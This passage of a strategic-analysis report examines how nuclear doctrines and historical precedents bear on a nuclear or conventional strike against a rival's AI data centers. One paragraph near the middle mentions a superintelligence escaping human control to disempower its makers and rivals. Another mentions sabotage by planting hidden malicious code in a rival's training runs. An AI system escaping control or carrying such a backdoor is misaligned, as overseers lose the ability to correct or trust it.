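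- reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons that cross the Russian border

If the United States fired four ballistic missiles at Russian data centers, the first condition would permit a nuclear reply while the missiles were still in flight. That condition sets no minimum number of missiles and does not require them to carry nuclear warheads, which fits the foreign ministry's earlier refusal to promise a milder reply to low-yield weapons. The condition for cruise missiles is stricter because it requires a massive launch. If the four warheads were on cruise missiles, Russia would probably have to wait until they exploded, when the second condition would apply.

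The condition on infrastructure is narrower than the American wording of 2018. A Russian data center would qualify only if its loss disrupted the nuclear response, for example because it processed missile warnings. A campus that trained commercial AI models would not qualify, so after a cyberattack on one, Russian leaders who wanted to justify nuclear use would have to stretch the fourth condition and argue that the loss threatened the country's sovereignty. That argument would be easier if they already believed that AI would decide Russia's survival.

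### China's no-first-use pledge

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first since its first nuclear test in 1964. It repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which says the pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years.

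An American nuclear strike on Chinese AI campuses would release China from its no-first-use pledge, because China would no longer be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge would still forbid a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, even one that destroyed every AI campus in the country. The value of the campuses makes no difference in either case. Of the three policies, only China's has no version of the second trigger.

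A Chinese nuclear strike on the United States would plainly break the pledge, since the white paper makes no exception for preventive attacks or for a rival close to superintelligence. American leaders would then have to decide whether to believe China's promise to stop, hours after China had broken a promise it had kept for more than 60 years. The United States has made no such pledge.

The table compares the three policies as they apply to AI facilities on home soil.

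| Policy | After a nuclear explosion | After non-nuclear damage to AI facilities | Before incoming missiles land |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Nuclear reply permitted | Permitted in a narrow range of cases, with no facilities named | Launch possible, though the United States does not rely on it |
| Russia, 2024 | Nuclear reply permitted | Permitted if the attack also meets one of the other listed conditions | Permitted on reliable data of a ballistic missile launch |
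| China, 2025 | Nuclear reply permitted | Nuclear reply ruled out | Unclear |

### When China would consider itself attacked

The last entry for China is unclear because the white paper commits the country to "striking only after being attacked" without defining when an attack begins. If an attack begins when a warhead explodes, China would have to wait until then to fire. If it begins at launch, China could fire while the American missiles were still in the air and claim that it had not struck first.

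China is improving its early warning and "rapid response", according to the white paper. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim that China is working toward an early warning counterstrike, a version of launch under attack that many analysts call launch on warning. The physical evidence for that claim is stronger than the white paper's wording. It includes the new satellites, radars and loaded silos, the rapid launches of December 2024 and, according to the Pentagon, a similar test in September 2023. These tests show that China could probably launch quickly, but not that its leaders have decided to do so whenever they receive a warning.

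China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now puts it at about 600 warheads. Analysts disagree about how much China's nuclear policy has changed. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that the strategy is old and only the main adversary is new. In Zhang's account, Chinese leaders have always fitted their forces to the enemy they feared most, which was once the Soviet Union. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that doctrine has changed, and that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of this than the number of warheads.

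The two accounts are compatible because China could keep its old rule of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation and still retaliate much sooner. For a strike on AI campuses, the timing matters more than the number of warheads. If Chinese leaders launched on warning, they would act before the explosions could show that the attack was limited, and the attacker's announcement might come too late to influence them.

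### Chinese views on controlling escalation

In a 2019 study, Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese strategists doubted a nuclear war could stay limited. Chinese doctrine was consistent with those doubts. According to the study, it provided only for retaliatory strikes and contained no clear plans for limited nuclear use. China also lacked tactical nuclear weapons. American scholars and officials were more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. Cunningham and Fravel warned that this combination of views could cause a war between the two countries to escalate rapidly.

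This difference would matter if the United States struck Chinese campuses. The Americans would be relying on China to recognize and respect a limit, while Chinese leaders might regard limited nuclear attack as an American illusion. If their doctrine still contains no limited options, they would also have to improvise any small reply. Ball expected American leaders in a nuclear war to face a choice between large-scale retaliation and no response, and Chinese leaders might face the same choice after the first four explosions.

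Some of this may have changed since 2019. The Biden administration expected Chinese leaders to gain more nuclear options, possibly including limited first use. New weapons would give China more ways to reply on a small scale, but would not by themselves persuade its leaders that a small exchange could stay small. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does. If so, an American attacker could misjudge how China would interpret the strike even if it had understood every Chinese policy document correctly.

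### From permission to a decision

Governments write these policies to frighten potential attackers, so the wording is a poor guide to what they would do. Russia's policy lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of its nuclear use as a principle of deterrence. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that the United States would keep "some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, interprets Russia's 2024 policy as an attempt to intimidate NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine. It concludes that Russia lowered its declared threshold without making nuclear use in the Ukraine war more likely.

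China's pledge is meant to reassure, but it is also easy to make, and outsiders cannot verify it. How a country handles its weapons is better evidence of what it would do. China stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which fits a policy of waiting, but it also has loaded silos, which fit a policy of firing quickly.

American officials doubt that a president would always order a nuclear reply when policy permits one. Colby warned that existing strategic options could lead to a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute, or "more plausibly" cause political leaders to refuse to use them. A president who had lost four data centers but still had the cities and nuclear forces intact would have good reasons to refuse. The limited options in the new review are meant to make a nuclear reply easier to order, so they may make one more likely.

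The published American, Russian and Chinese policies all leave the size of the reply open, so those countries' leaders could choose a small reply or a non-nuclear one without contradicting them. India, however, announced in 2003 that it would retaliate massively for a nuclear first strike. An Indian prime minister who wanted to answer four warheads with four, or with none, would have to go back on that promise in public.

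## How much governments stake on their AI projects

American, Russian and Chinese policies would all permit a nuclear reply to four explosions at data centers, even if the data centers were worth very little. What they were worth would affect how large the reply was and how soon it came. The victim's leaders could believe that the strike threatened any of three things:

- their country's sovereignty, because a foreign power has used nuclear weapons on its territory and is now telling it what it may build there
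- its place in the AI race, because it has lost chips, buildings and time
- its future safety, because the attacker may now go on to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage

Leaders worried about sovereignty want to show that nobody can attack their country and profit from it. They can wait a week to retaliate, and can choose a target unrelated to AI. Leaders worried about the AI race might put rebuilding ahead of retaliation. Leaders who fear the attacker will gain a decisive advantage have a reason to hit its AI project before the project gets much further.

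A nuclear strike would threaten a state's sovereignty even if it hit four steel mills instead of AI facilities, and Delaney calls protecting sovereignty the highest priority of most countries. It is much less certain how much governments care about the AI race, or how much they fear what a rival might do after winning it.

### American statements and spending

President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has promised to remove regulations that might slow American companies down. Rendall and colleagues quote these statements and note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI.

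*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) noted that this idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

Military spending on the leading AI companies also looks modest for a government that thinks its survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, compared with up to $9 billion for the 2022 cloud contracts. But private companies do most of the advanced AI work in the United States, so the federal budget is a poor measure of what the country would lose in a strike.

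An attacker might be wrong to hope that private ownership of the campuses, by companies like Amazon and Google, would make it easier for a president to hold back. The two governments may see those companies differently. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese leaders could therefore believe they were destroying a state project, while Americans saw a nuclear attack on civilian businesses.

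Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They evidently thought there was something to negotiate, though this does not show that either leader would accept losing the race.

### How much AGI matters in Beijing

The fullest recent assessment of China's aims is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes, a former national security aide in the Obama administration, wrote for the think tank CNAS. Stokes considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a messy mixture of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

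Two other assessments support this. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever lead to superintelligence.

Chinese officials publicly describe AI as a national achievement and a field for cooperation. On September 9, 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered an American accusation that Chinese companies were copying American models. She called China's progress the result of technological self-reliance and said that two major AI powers should cooperate, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper (*美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企，外交部回应*, 2026). Five days later, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading "threat narratives" about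 AI served nobody's interests, China Military Online reported (*外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*).

Diplomats have good reason to talk this way whatever their leaders think in private, so Stokes's assessment is better evidence than these statements. It suggests that Chinese leaders would not see the destruction of four campuses primarily as the loss of a superintelligence project. They might still see it as a serious economic loss, because a government that wants AI in its factories and hospitals needs data centers even if it never tries to build AGI.

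The assessment describes peacetime priorities, which a nuclear attack could change within hours. Chinese leaders who had paid little attention to superintelligence would have to ask why the United States had thought preventing it was worth a nuclear attack.

### Chinese reactions to talk of a strike

Stokes's report also recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. The options ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI. The Shanghai news site Guancha reported these remarks in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), drawing on the *South China Morning Post*.

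The proposal met resistance in the United States. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, said it was extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might or might not use them in future. Stokes himself accepted that such a strike could drag the two countries into full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet i-Media.

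Guancha replied that competition in technology is no reason for war, and noted that a think tank's report is not a government decision. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the state-run *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He said it should first hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States, for which he suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

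Hu's reasoning is mostly about sovereignty. He wrote about American hegemony and argued that an attack on mainland China should automatically make the American homeland a target. He did not argue that AGI was vital to China's survival. His reasoning would also apply to an attack on a port, and more strongly to a nuclear attack, which he did not discuss.

Hu's plan would also be hard to keep conventional, because American officers probably could not tell whether the incoming missile was nuclear. Hu wrote that he wanted to deter a war, not start one. A commentator can also make threats that a government would never carry out.

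Neither Mao nor Guo was answering a question about the strike proposal, and neither addressed it. On September 24, a reporter asked the defense ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about relations between the two militaries, and he spoke of building "constructive strategic stability" (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2026). Xi was on a state visit to the United States that day, and the two governments had been preparing their first formal talks on AI safety, so Chinese officials had a reason to stay calm in public. Hu gave another explanation, writing that officials on both sides avoid discussing an extreme showdown openly. Chinese officials' restraint is therefore very weak evidence of what they would do after an attack.

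### Whether losing the race would endanger a nuclear state

If a rival's AI could one day disarm the victim, losing the race would threaten the victim's survival. Otherwise, the victim would lose wealth and influence but could still deter an invasion. The political scientist James Fearon argues for the second view in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

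Fearon contends that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defense against the weapons that survive. Both tasks are extremely complex, and no state can fully test either one under real conditions before relying on it. The defender can also respond with decoys, random movements, computers disconnected from outside networks, and other ways to deliver its warheads. So even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade another nuclear power.

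A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding a disarming attack would be. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile missile launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so there is about a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives, and one could be enough to destroy a city. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time against each launcher.

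The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the attempts to stop each missile succeed or fail independently. If an attacker used AI to find a way to block the launch order to every missile at once, it would not have to succeed 100 separate times. Fearon's point about testing would then matter more, because the attacker could not be sure the method worked until it had started the war. Delaney considers a similar scheme, in which tiny drones jam an enemy's missiles in their launchers, and thinks it might leave dozens of warheads usable.

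Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would have to convert it into wealth, military capability or political influence, and the AI would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. This would take time, which a state whose AI facilities had been struck could use to catch up. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China develops it first, which would make little sense if coming second meant immediate defeat.

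Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

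Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon in the same way. Even unjustified fears of a first strike, they write, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about which was ahead. This problem would be worst after a strike, when the victim's analysts would have to judge under extreme pressure how far the attacker's AI had progressed.

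Most of these replies don't refute Fearon's technical argument, which is mainly about what AI could achieve. They are about what frightened leaders might do, so they are more useful for predicting the victim's first reaction. But Fearon's argument could still influence that reaction if the victim's advisers made it, because leaders who are confident in their second-strike force have less reason to panic about the next few years.

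The argument is more reassuring for the United States than for China. Fearon has in mind a well-prepared nuclear power, and the United States, which keeps submarines on patrol, fits that description better than China, which keeps launchers in known garrisons in peacetime. Chinese leaders might agree that a secure deterrent would protect them from superintelligence but doubt that they have one.

Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection against an AI that escapes human control. Delaney notes that a superintelligence with its own goals could disempower both the country that built it and that country's rivals. Threatening the attacker's leaders would not help if they no longer controlled the system. A victim that took this danger seriously would want the attacker's project stopped even if it trusted the attacker's intentions.

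Fearon thinks the larger danger is that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons and undermine societies from within. A nuclear response would not reduce this danger unless it also slowed the spread of the technology.

### Whether the attacker's belief would spread to the victim

An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons against data centers must believe that its rival's AI is exceptionally dangerous. Katzke and Futerman explain why one side is unlikely to hold this belief alone. They start from the case for an American race to superintelligence, which assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

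They do not defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts them must also accept that a rival would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. The reasons for racing are therefore also reasons to think the race is dangerous. The danger would be lower only if the rival did not understand the technology's importance, did not know about the project, or thought it could still win the race.

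They also consider that a rival might limit its attack, because full nuclear retaliation would threaten its survival as much as American superintelligence would. The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited.

After the strike, the victim could use the same argument to justify striking the attacker's AI project, which is another instance of the commitment problem. An attacker who accepts the argument cannot consistently expect the victim to ignore it.

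The victim's leaders might reject this argument, however, because they believe that superintelligence is impossible or decades away, and that their rival has made a terrible mistake. They would want to punish it for the attack, but would have no particular reason to hurry or to aim at data centers.

Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might be unsure about. Their paper concerns fear of an American advantage before any attack, but the list also works for a victim:

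- whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage
- whether this particular state is on course to get one
- whether that state would use it to destroy the other's sovereignty

Leaders need to believe all three before they conclude that the attacker's AI threatens their country's existence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the strike they put the chance of the first at 50%. If it is true, they see a 40% chance that the rival will get such an advantage, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it against them. The overall chance is

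0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

or 10%. The strike gives them reasons to raise all three figures. The attacker's analysts might know something about the technology that the victim's do not. The attacker now has less competition. And it has just shown that it will use nuclear weapons to get ahead. If the three figures rise to 70%, 60% and 90%, the overall chance becomes

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.38

or nearly four times as high. The strike could therefore create much of the fear that would make a harsh reply more likely, even in a government that had given little thought to superintelligence.

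The increase would be smaller if the attacker had plainly misread the evidence. If the destroyed campuses had been running a national cloud service, for example, the victim's leaders would have less respect for the attacker's judgment about AI and little reason to raise the first figure. They would still raise the third figure sharply, because an attacker that makes such mistakes and uses nuclear weapons is dangerous whatever its AI can do.

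Few analysts expect matters to go this far. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that push states toward preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of current opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

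Leaders' beliefs about AI are one of the main factors. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, saw a dilemma in a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Informing politicians about powerful AI seems obviously right, but those convinced of its power are also more likely to consider an attack.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly knows what it is protecting and may expect its AI to help it fight, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger.

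An attack to preserve a monopoly would frighten the victim more than an attack by a state that was behind and struck to avoid defeat. The monopolist would already have AGI, so the victim could not dismiss the danger as speculation, and the attack would have destroyed the victim's best means of catching up. A victim attacked by a state that was behind might still have better models and more skilled staff than its attacker, and less reason to fear the next few years.

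Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that neither race and will race only if it expects the other to. They recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways to verify that both sides comply. After a nuclear strike, the two sides would trust each other far less, although both would have stronger evidence of where a race can lead.

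### What four warheads would and would not destroy

A nuclear explosion at a campus would destroy the chips, the buildings and the power and cooling equipment, and kill many of the people working there. It would probably not destroy the AI models. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Weights are stored as computer files, and a company that runs a model at several sites needs a copy at each. A training run in progress is more vulnerable, because the newest weights may exist only at the campus where it is running.

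The methods for building the model would also survive in computer code, documents and the memories of the people who developed them. Many of those people work in city offices far from the data centers, and a strike confined to four remote campuses would leave most of them alive. Delaney treats the assassination of leading researchers as a separate form of attack.

The victim would therefore keep much of its AI knowledge but lose much of what it needs to make further progress. It could keep running its existing models wherever it still had chips. Delaney suggests that a country under attack could also continue training in hardened underground data centers, or spread a training run across many sites, but he adds that either change would take a lot of time, effort and money.

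Sabotage before the strike could reduce the value of what survived. Delaney points out that an attacker might insert hidden malicious code into a rival's training runs, or just claim to have. After months of cyberattacks, a government could have a complete set of model weights and still not trust them with military work.

Few estimates of rebuilding time have been published. Delaney writes that the electromagnetic pulse attack at the top of his escalation ladder could set American AI back by years. That attack would also damage the power grid, whereas a strike on four campuses would leave most of the grid and the chip supply working.

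A rough calculation shows what the delay depends on. Let *s* be the share of its compute that the victim loses, and *T* the number of months it takes to replace it. If the victim rebuilds at a steady pace, it is missing *s* at the start and nothing at the end, or half of *s* on average. The total loss, measured in months of the country's normal computing, is

s × T / 2

The table gives three invented cases.

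| Share of compute lost | Time to rebuild | Computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 24 months | 2.4 months |
| 60% | 24 months | 7.2 months |

If the attacker destroys only a fifth of the victim's chips, the victim loses less than three months' worth of computing, even if rebuilding takes two years. These figures assume that the remaining chips can take over the most important work. If the most advanced training run needs more chips in one place than any surviving campus has, it could be delayed for most of the rebuilding period. The government could shorten the delay by taking chips from other users, but this would do some harm to the rest of the economy.

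Replacement chips might take the longest to get. After a Chinese nuclear strike, the United States could not count on deliveries from Taiwan. American export controls already limit which chips China can buy, and after an American strike China would have to depend even more on its own plants. If the attacker also hit chip plants, *T* and the victim's loss would both grow, even if the victim lost no more data centers.

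The effect on the race also depends on who was ahead. According to Guancha, Stokes's report cites an Epoch AI assessment that the United States leads China by "months" in advanced models. If a Chinese strike set the United States back two or three months, the two countries might end up roughly level. American leaders would have lost their advantage but would not be at China's mercy. If an American strike set China back by the same amount, China would fall further behind, and its leaders would have more reason to fear what came next.

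Frelinger and Mueller, like Mazarr, advise the United States to limit the damage in advance by making its AI industry more resilient. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), they also advise it to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to preserve as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race.

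The harm from a delay of a few months depends on how fast AI is improving. The victim can regain most of the lost ground if progress is steady, but a delay of two or three months could leave it several generations behind if the attacker's AI systems have started to design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed that stage as the red line for sabotage, so a strike might come when a delay would harm the victim most.

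## How states answered past attacks on nuclear programs and forces

The closest precedents for a strike on AI facilities are attacks and threats against nuclear programs and nuclear forces. A state usually attacks a nuclear program to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it might attack an AI project for the same reason. Strikes on bombers, warning radars or command posts are different because the victim needs those assets to deter an attack today.

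The table lists the cases and shows which side had nuclear weapons.

| Case | Target | Who had nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Chinese nuclear sites (threatened only) | Both, though China had very few |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A suspected reactor | The attacker, though Israel has never confirmed it |
| United States and Iran, June 2025 | Three nuclear sites | The attacker |
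| United States, Israel and Iran, February 2026 | Leaders, missile sites and the navy | The attackers |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Alleged militant camps, then air bases | Both |
| Ukraine and Russia, 2024 and 2025 | Warning radars and bombers | The victim |

### Soviet threats against China, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops killed a group of Soviet guards on a disputed river island. Moscow then combined offers of talks with hints of a nuclear attack on China's nuclear facilities (Gerson 2010, *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*). China dismissed the first hints, which came through newspapers and radio. It began to believe them in August, when Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang and the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to such an attack.

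China said it would answer the threatened limited strike with all-out war. In September, Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport and warned him that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. China had fewer than 10 medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, so the threat relied on its huge army and a long ground war.

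Kosygin assured Zhou that the Soviet Union did not want war. When Chinese leaders studied the minutes, they noticed that he had not specifically ruled out a nuclear attack. They also learned that no senior officials had met his plane when he got home, and took this as a sign that he did not speak for his government. Mao Zedong and his deputy Lin Biao decided that the visit had been a smokescreen.

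China's leaders expected a surprise attack on three occasions: at the airport meeting, on National Day on October 1, and when the Soviet delegation arrived for border talks later that month. When nothing happened on October 1, they became more worried. They left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino-Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Lin had sent the order without Mao's prior approval, and it included a type of missile not yet in service.

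The Soviet plane landed without incident and the talks began. Gerson found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike. Its threats were probably meant to make China negotiate. They succeeded, but they also frightened Chinese leaders far more than Moscow had intended.

After a strike on AI campuses, the victim's leaders would probably study the attacker's announcement just as closely. A promise to fire no more weapons at AI facilities, for example, would not cover command posts. The 1969 crisis also casts doubt on the idea that waiting calms a victim. In the worked example on warning systems, leaders became less suspicious as the evidence came in, but Mao and Lin treated the lack of an attack as a sign that one was coming. China's leaders today have less reason to panic because they have a far larger arsenal and much better sensors, but Mao fled the capital even though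 the Soviet Union had not fired anything at China's nuclear sites.

### Israel's strike on Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later found that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, so it made no promise at the time that the attack would be limited. According to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*, officials kept quiet because they feared that Syria would retaliate and start a war.

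The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes this silence as a "zone of deniability" that would let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating. Assad had broken Syria's obligation to report the reactor to the IAEA. A team of psychologists had assessed him, and Israeli officials expected him to keep the matter quiet rather than admit both the reactor and its loss. Syria at first denied everything, according to Ynet.

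Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* notes that Syria did not retaliate over the following decade, although Israel attacked it again. The later attacks had little to do with the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018) reports well over 100 air strikes during Syria's civil war, most of them apparently aimed at weapons shipments to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah.

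Many experts had expected a much harsher reply. Israel's military planned for missile attacks on large cities, according to Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018). Brookings' *Iran*, published soon after the strike, called some kind of retaliation "all but certain". Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, believed Assad would start an all-out war if American bombers destroyed the reactor, and Ynet quotes him admitting his analysts were wrong. But their prediction was about an American attack, which would have been harder for Assad to ignore than a quiet Israeli one.

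Nobody could deny four nuclear explosions, so the victim of a strike on AI campuses could not save face as Assad did. The attacker could not stay silent either if it wanted the victim to believe the strike was over. Announcing the strike might reduce the victim's fear of more warheads, but it would also make inaction more humiliating.

### American strikes on Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, cutting short nuclear talks between Iran and the United States, which later joined the attack. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, American forces dropped 14 bunker-buster bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz and fired Tomahawk missiles at a third, Isfahan. The short list of targets was a clear sign that the American part of the war was limited.

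Iran replied a day later by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) calls the attack largely symbolic. American and allied forces intercepted 13 of the missiles and let the other continue because it was not heading for anything important, and nobody was hurt.

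Iran's Supreme National Security Council said Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, and had chosen Al Udeid because the base was outside populated areas (KLKN-TV's *Iran says missile attack matched number of US bombs*). The statement also quoted a Quran verse about answering an assault in the same way, according to India TV. President Trump called the attack "a very weak response, which we expected" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*). The same day, Iran agreed to a ceasefire that the United States had proposed and Qatar had mediated.

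Iran fired 14 missiles to match the number of American bombs, leaving the Tomahawks out of its count. The missiles hurt nobody, and their effect did not match the damage to Iran's nuclear sites. But both governments could easily recognize the number, like the conspicuous limits Schelling describes in his work on tacit bargaining. By explaining that it had matched the bombs, Iran also implied that its retaliation was complete.

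A government that had lost four campuses could copy this method and announce that it would use four warheads, but making the reply harmless would be much harder. Iran used conventional missiles against a well-defended base, so it could appear to retaliate while doing little damage. A nuclear warhead that got through would do enormous damage unless the government aimed it at empty land or sea.

### The second attack on Iran, February 2026

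The June ceasefire did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Iran said it had not enriched uranium since June, but it kept IAEA inspectors out of the bombed sites, and Washington claimed Iran was rebuilding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump threatened military action and began the largest American buildup in the region since 2003, according to Surf Wiki.

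On February 28, two days after the latest talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. They hit missile sites, warships and navy headquarters, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in his compound. *What to know about the new US-Israel attacks on Iran* (Melley, 2026) reports that their aims included destroying Iran's military capabilities as well as preventing it from building a nuclear weapon. *American, Israeli strike on Iran came 2 days after latest talks* (Melley, 2026) reports that Trump also urged Iranians to "take over". Iran's rulers had good reason to think that the attackers wanted to remove them.

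This time Iran fired hundreds of drones and ballistic missiles at Israel, American bases and Arab countries aligned with the United States, according to an encyclopedia article hosted by CARNET. Iranian drones also hit data centers in the Gulf. Khamenei's death did not prevent a large reply, although it was unclear on the first day who was running Iran (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026*, 2026). The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8 and later extended it indefinitely (Dawn, *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes*, 2026).

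### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said were terrorist camps. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) quotes an Indian spokesperson calling the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature" and notes that India hit no military targets. India also claims it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop if Pakistan did not escalate.

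This is close to what an attacker would say after striking four AI campuses, and Pakistan rejected it. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. Indians generally thought the crisis began with the killings in Kashmir and that the air strikes were a justified reply, while Pakistanis thought it began with the air strikes.

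Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft on the first day, probably several of them, and could have stopped there. Instead it appears to have sent drones into India that night. India answered by attacking Pakistani air defenses and said it was acting "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian reply as a new attack. India also struck Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while the drones had gone to smaller cities in India.

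On May 10 India hit at least 11 military sites, including Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The base is a little over a kilometer from the offices of the Strategic Plans Division, which plans for and oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An American official told the *New York Times* that Pakistan's deepest fear was decapitation of its nuclear command, and that the strike could have looked like a warning that India could do it (The Week, *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US*, 2025). Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear (Outlook India, *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike*). Sanaullah had a political interest in making India look reckless, but such a short warning time is plausible for a fast cruise missile fired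 from a neighboring country.

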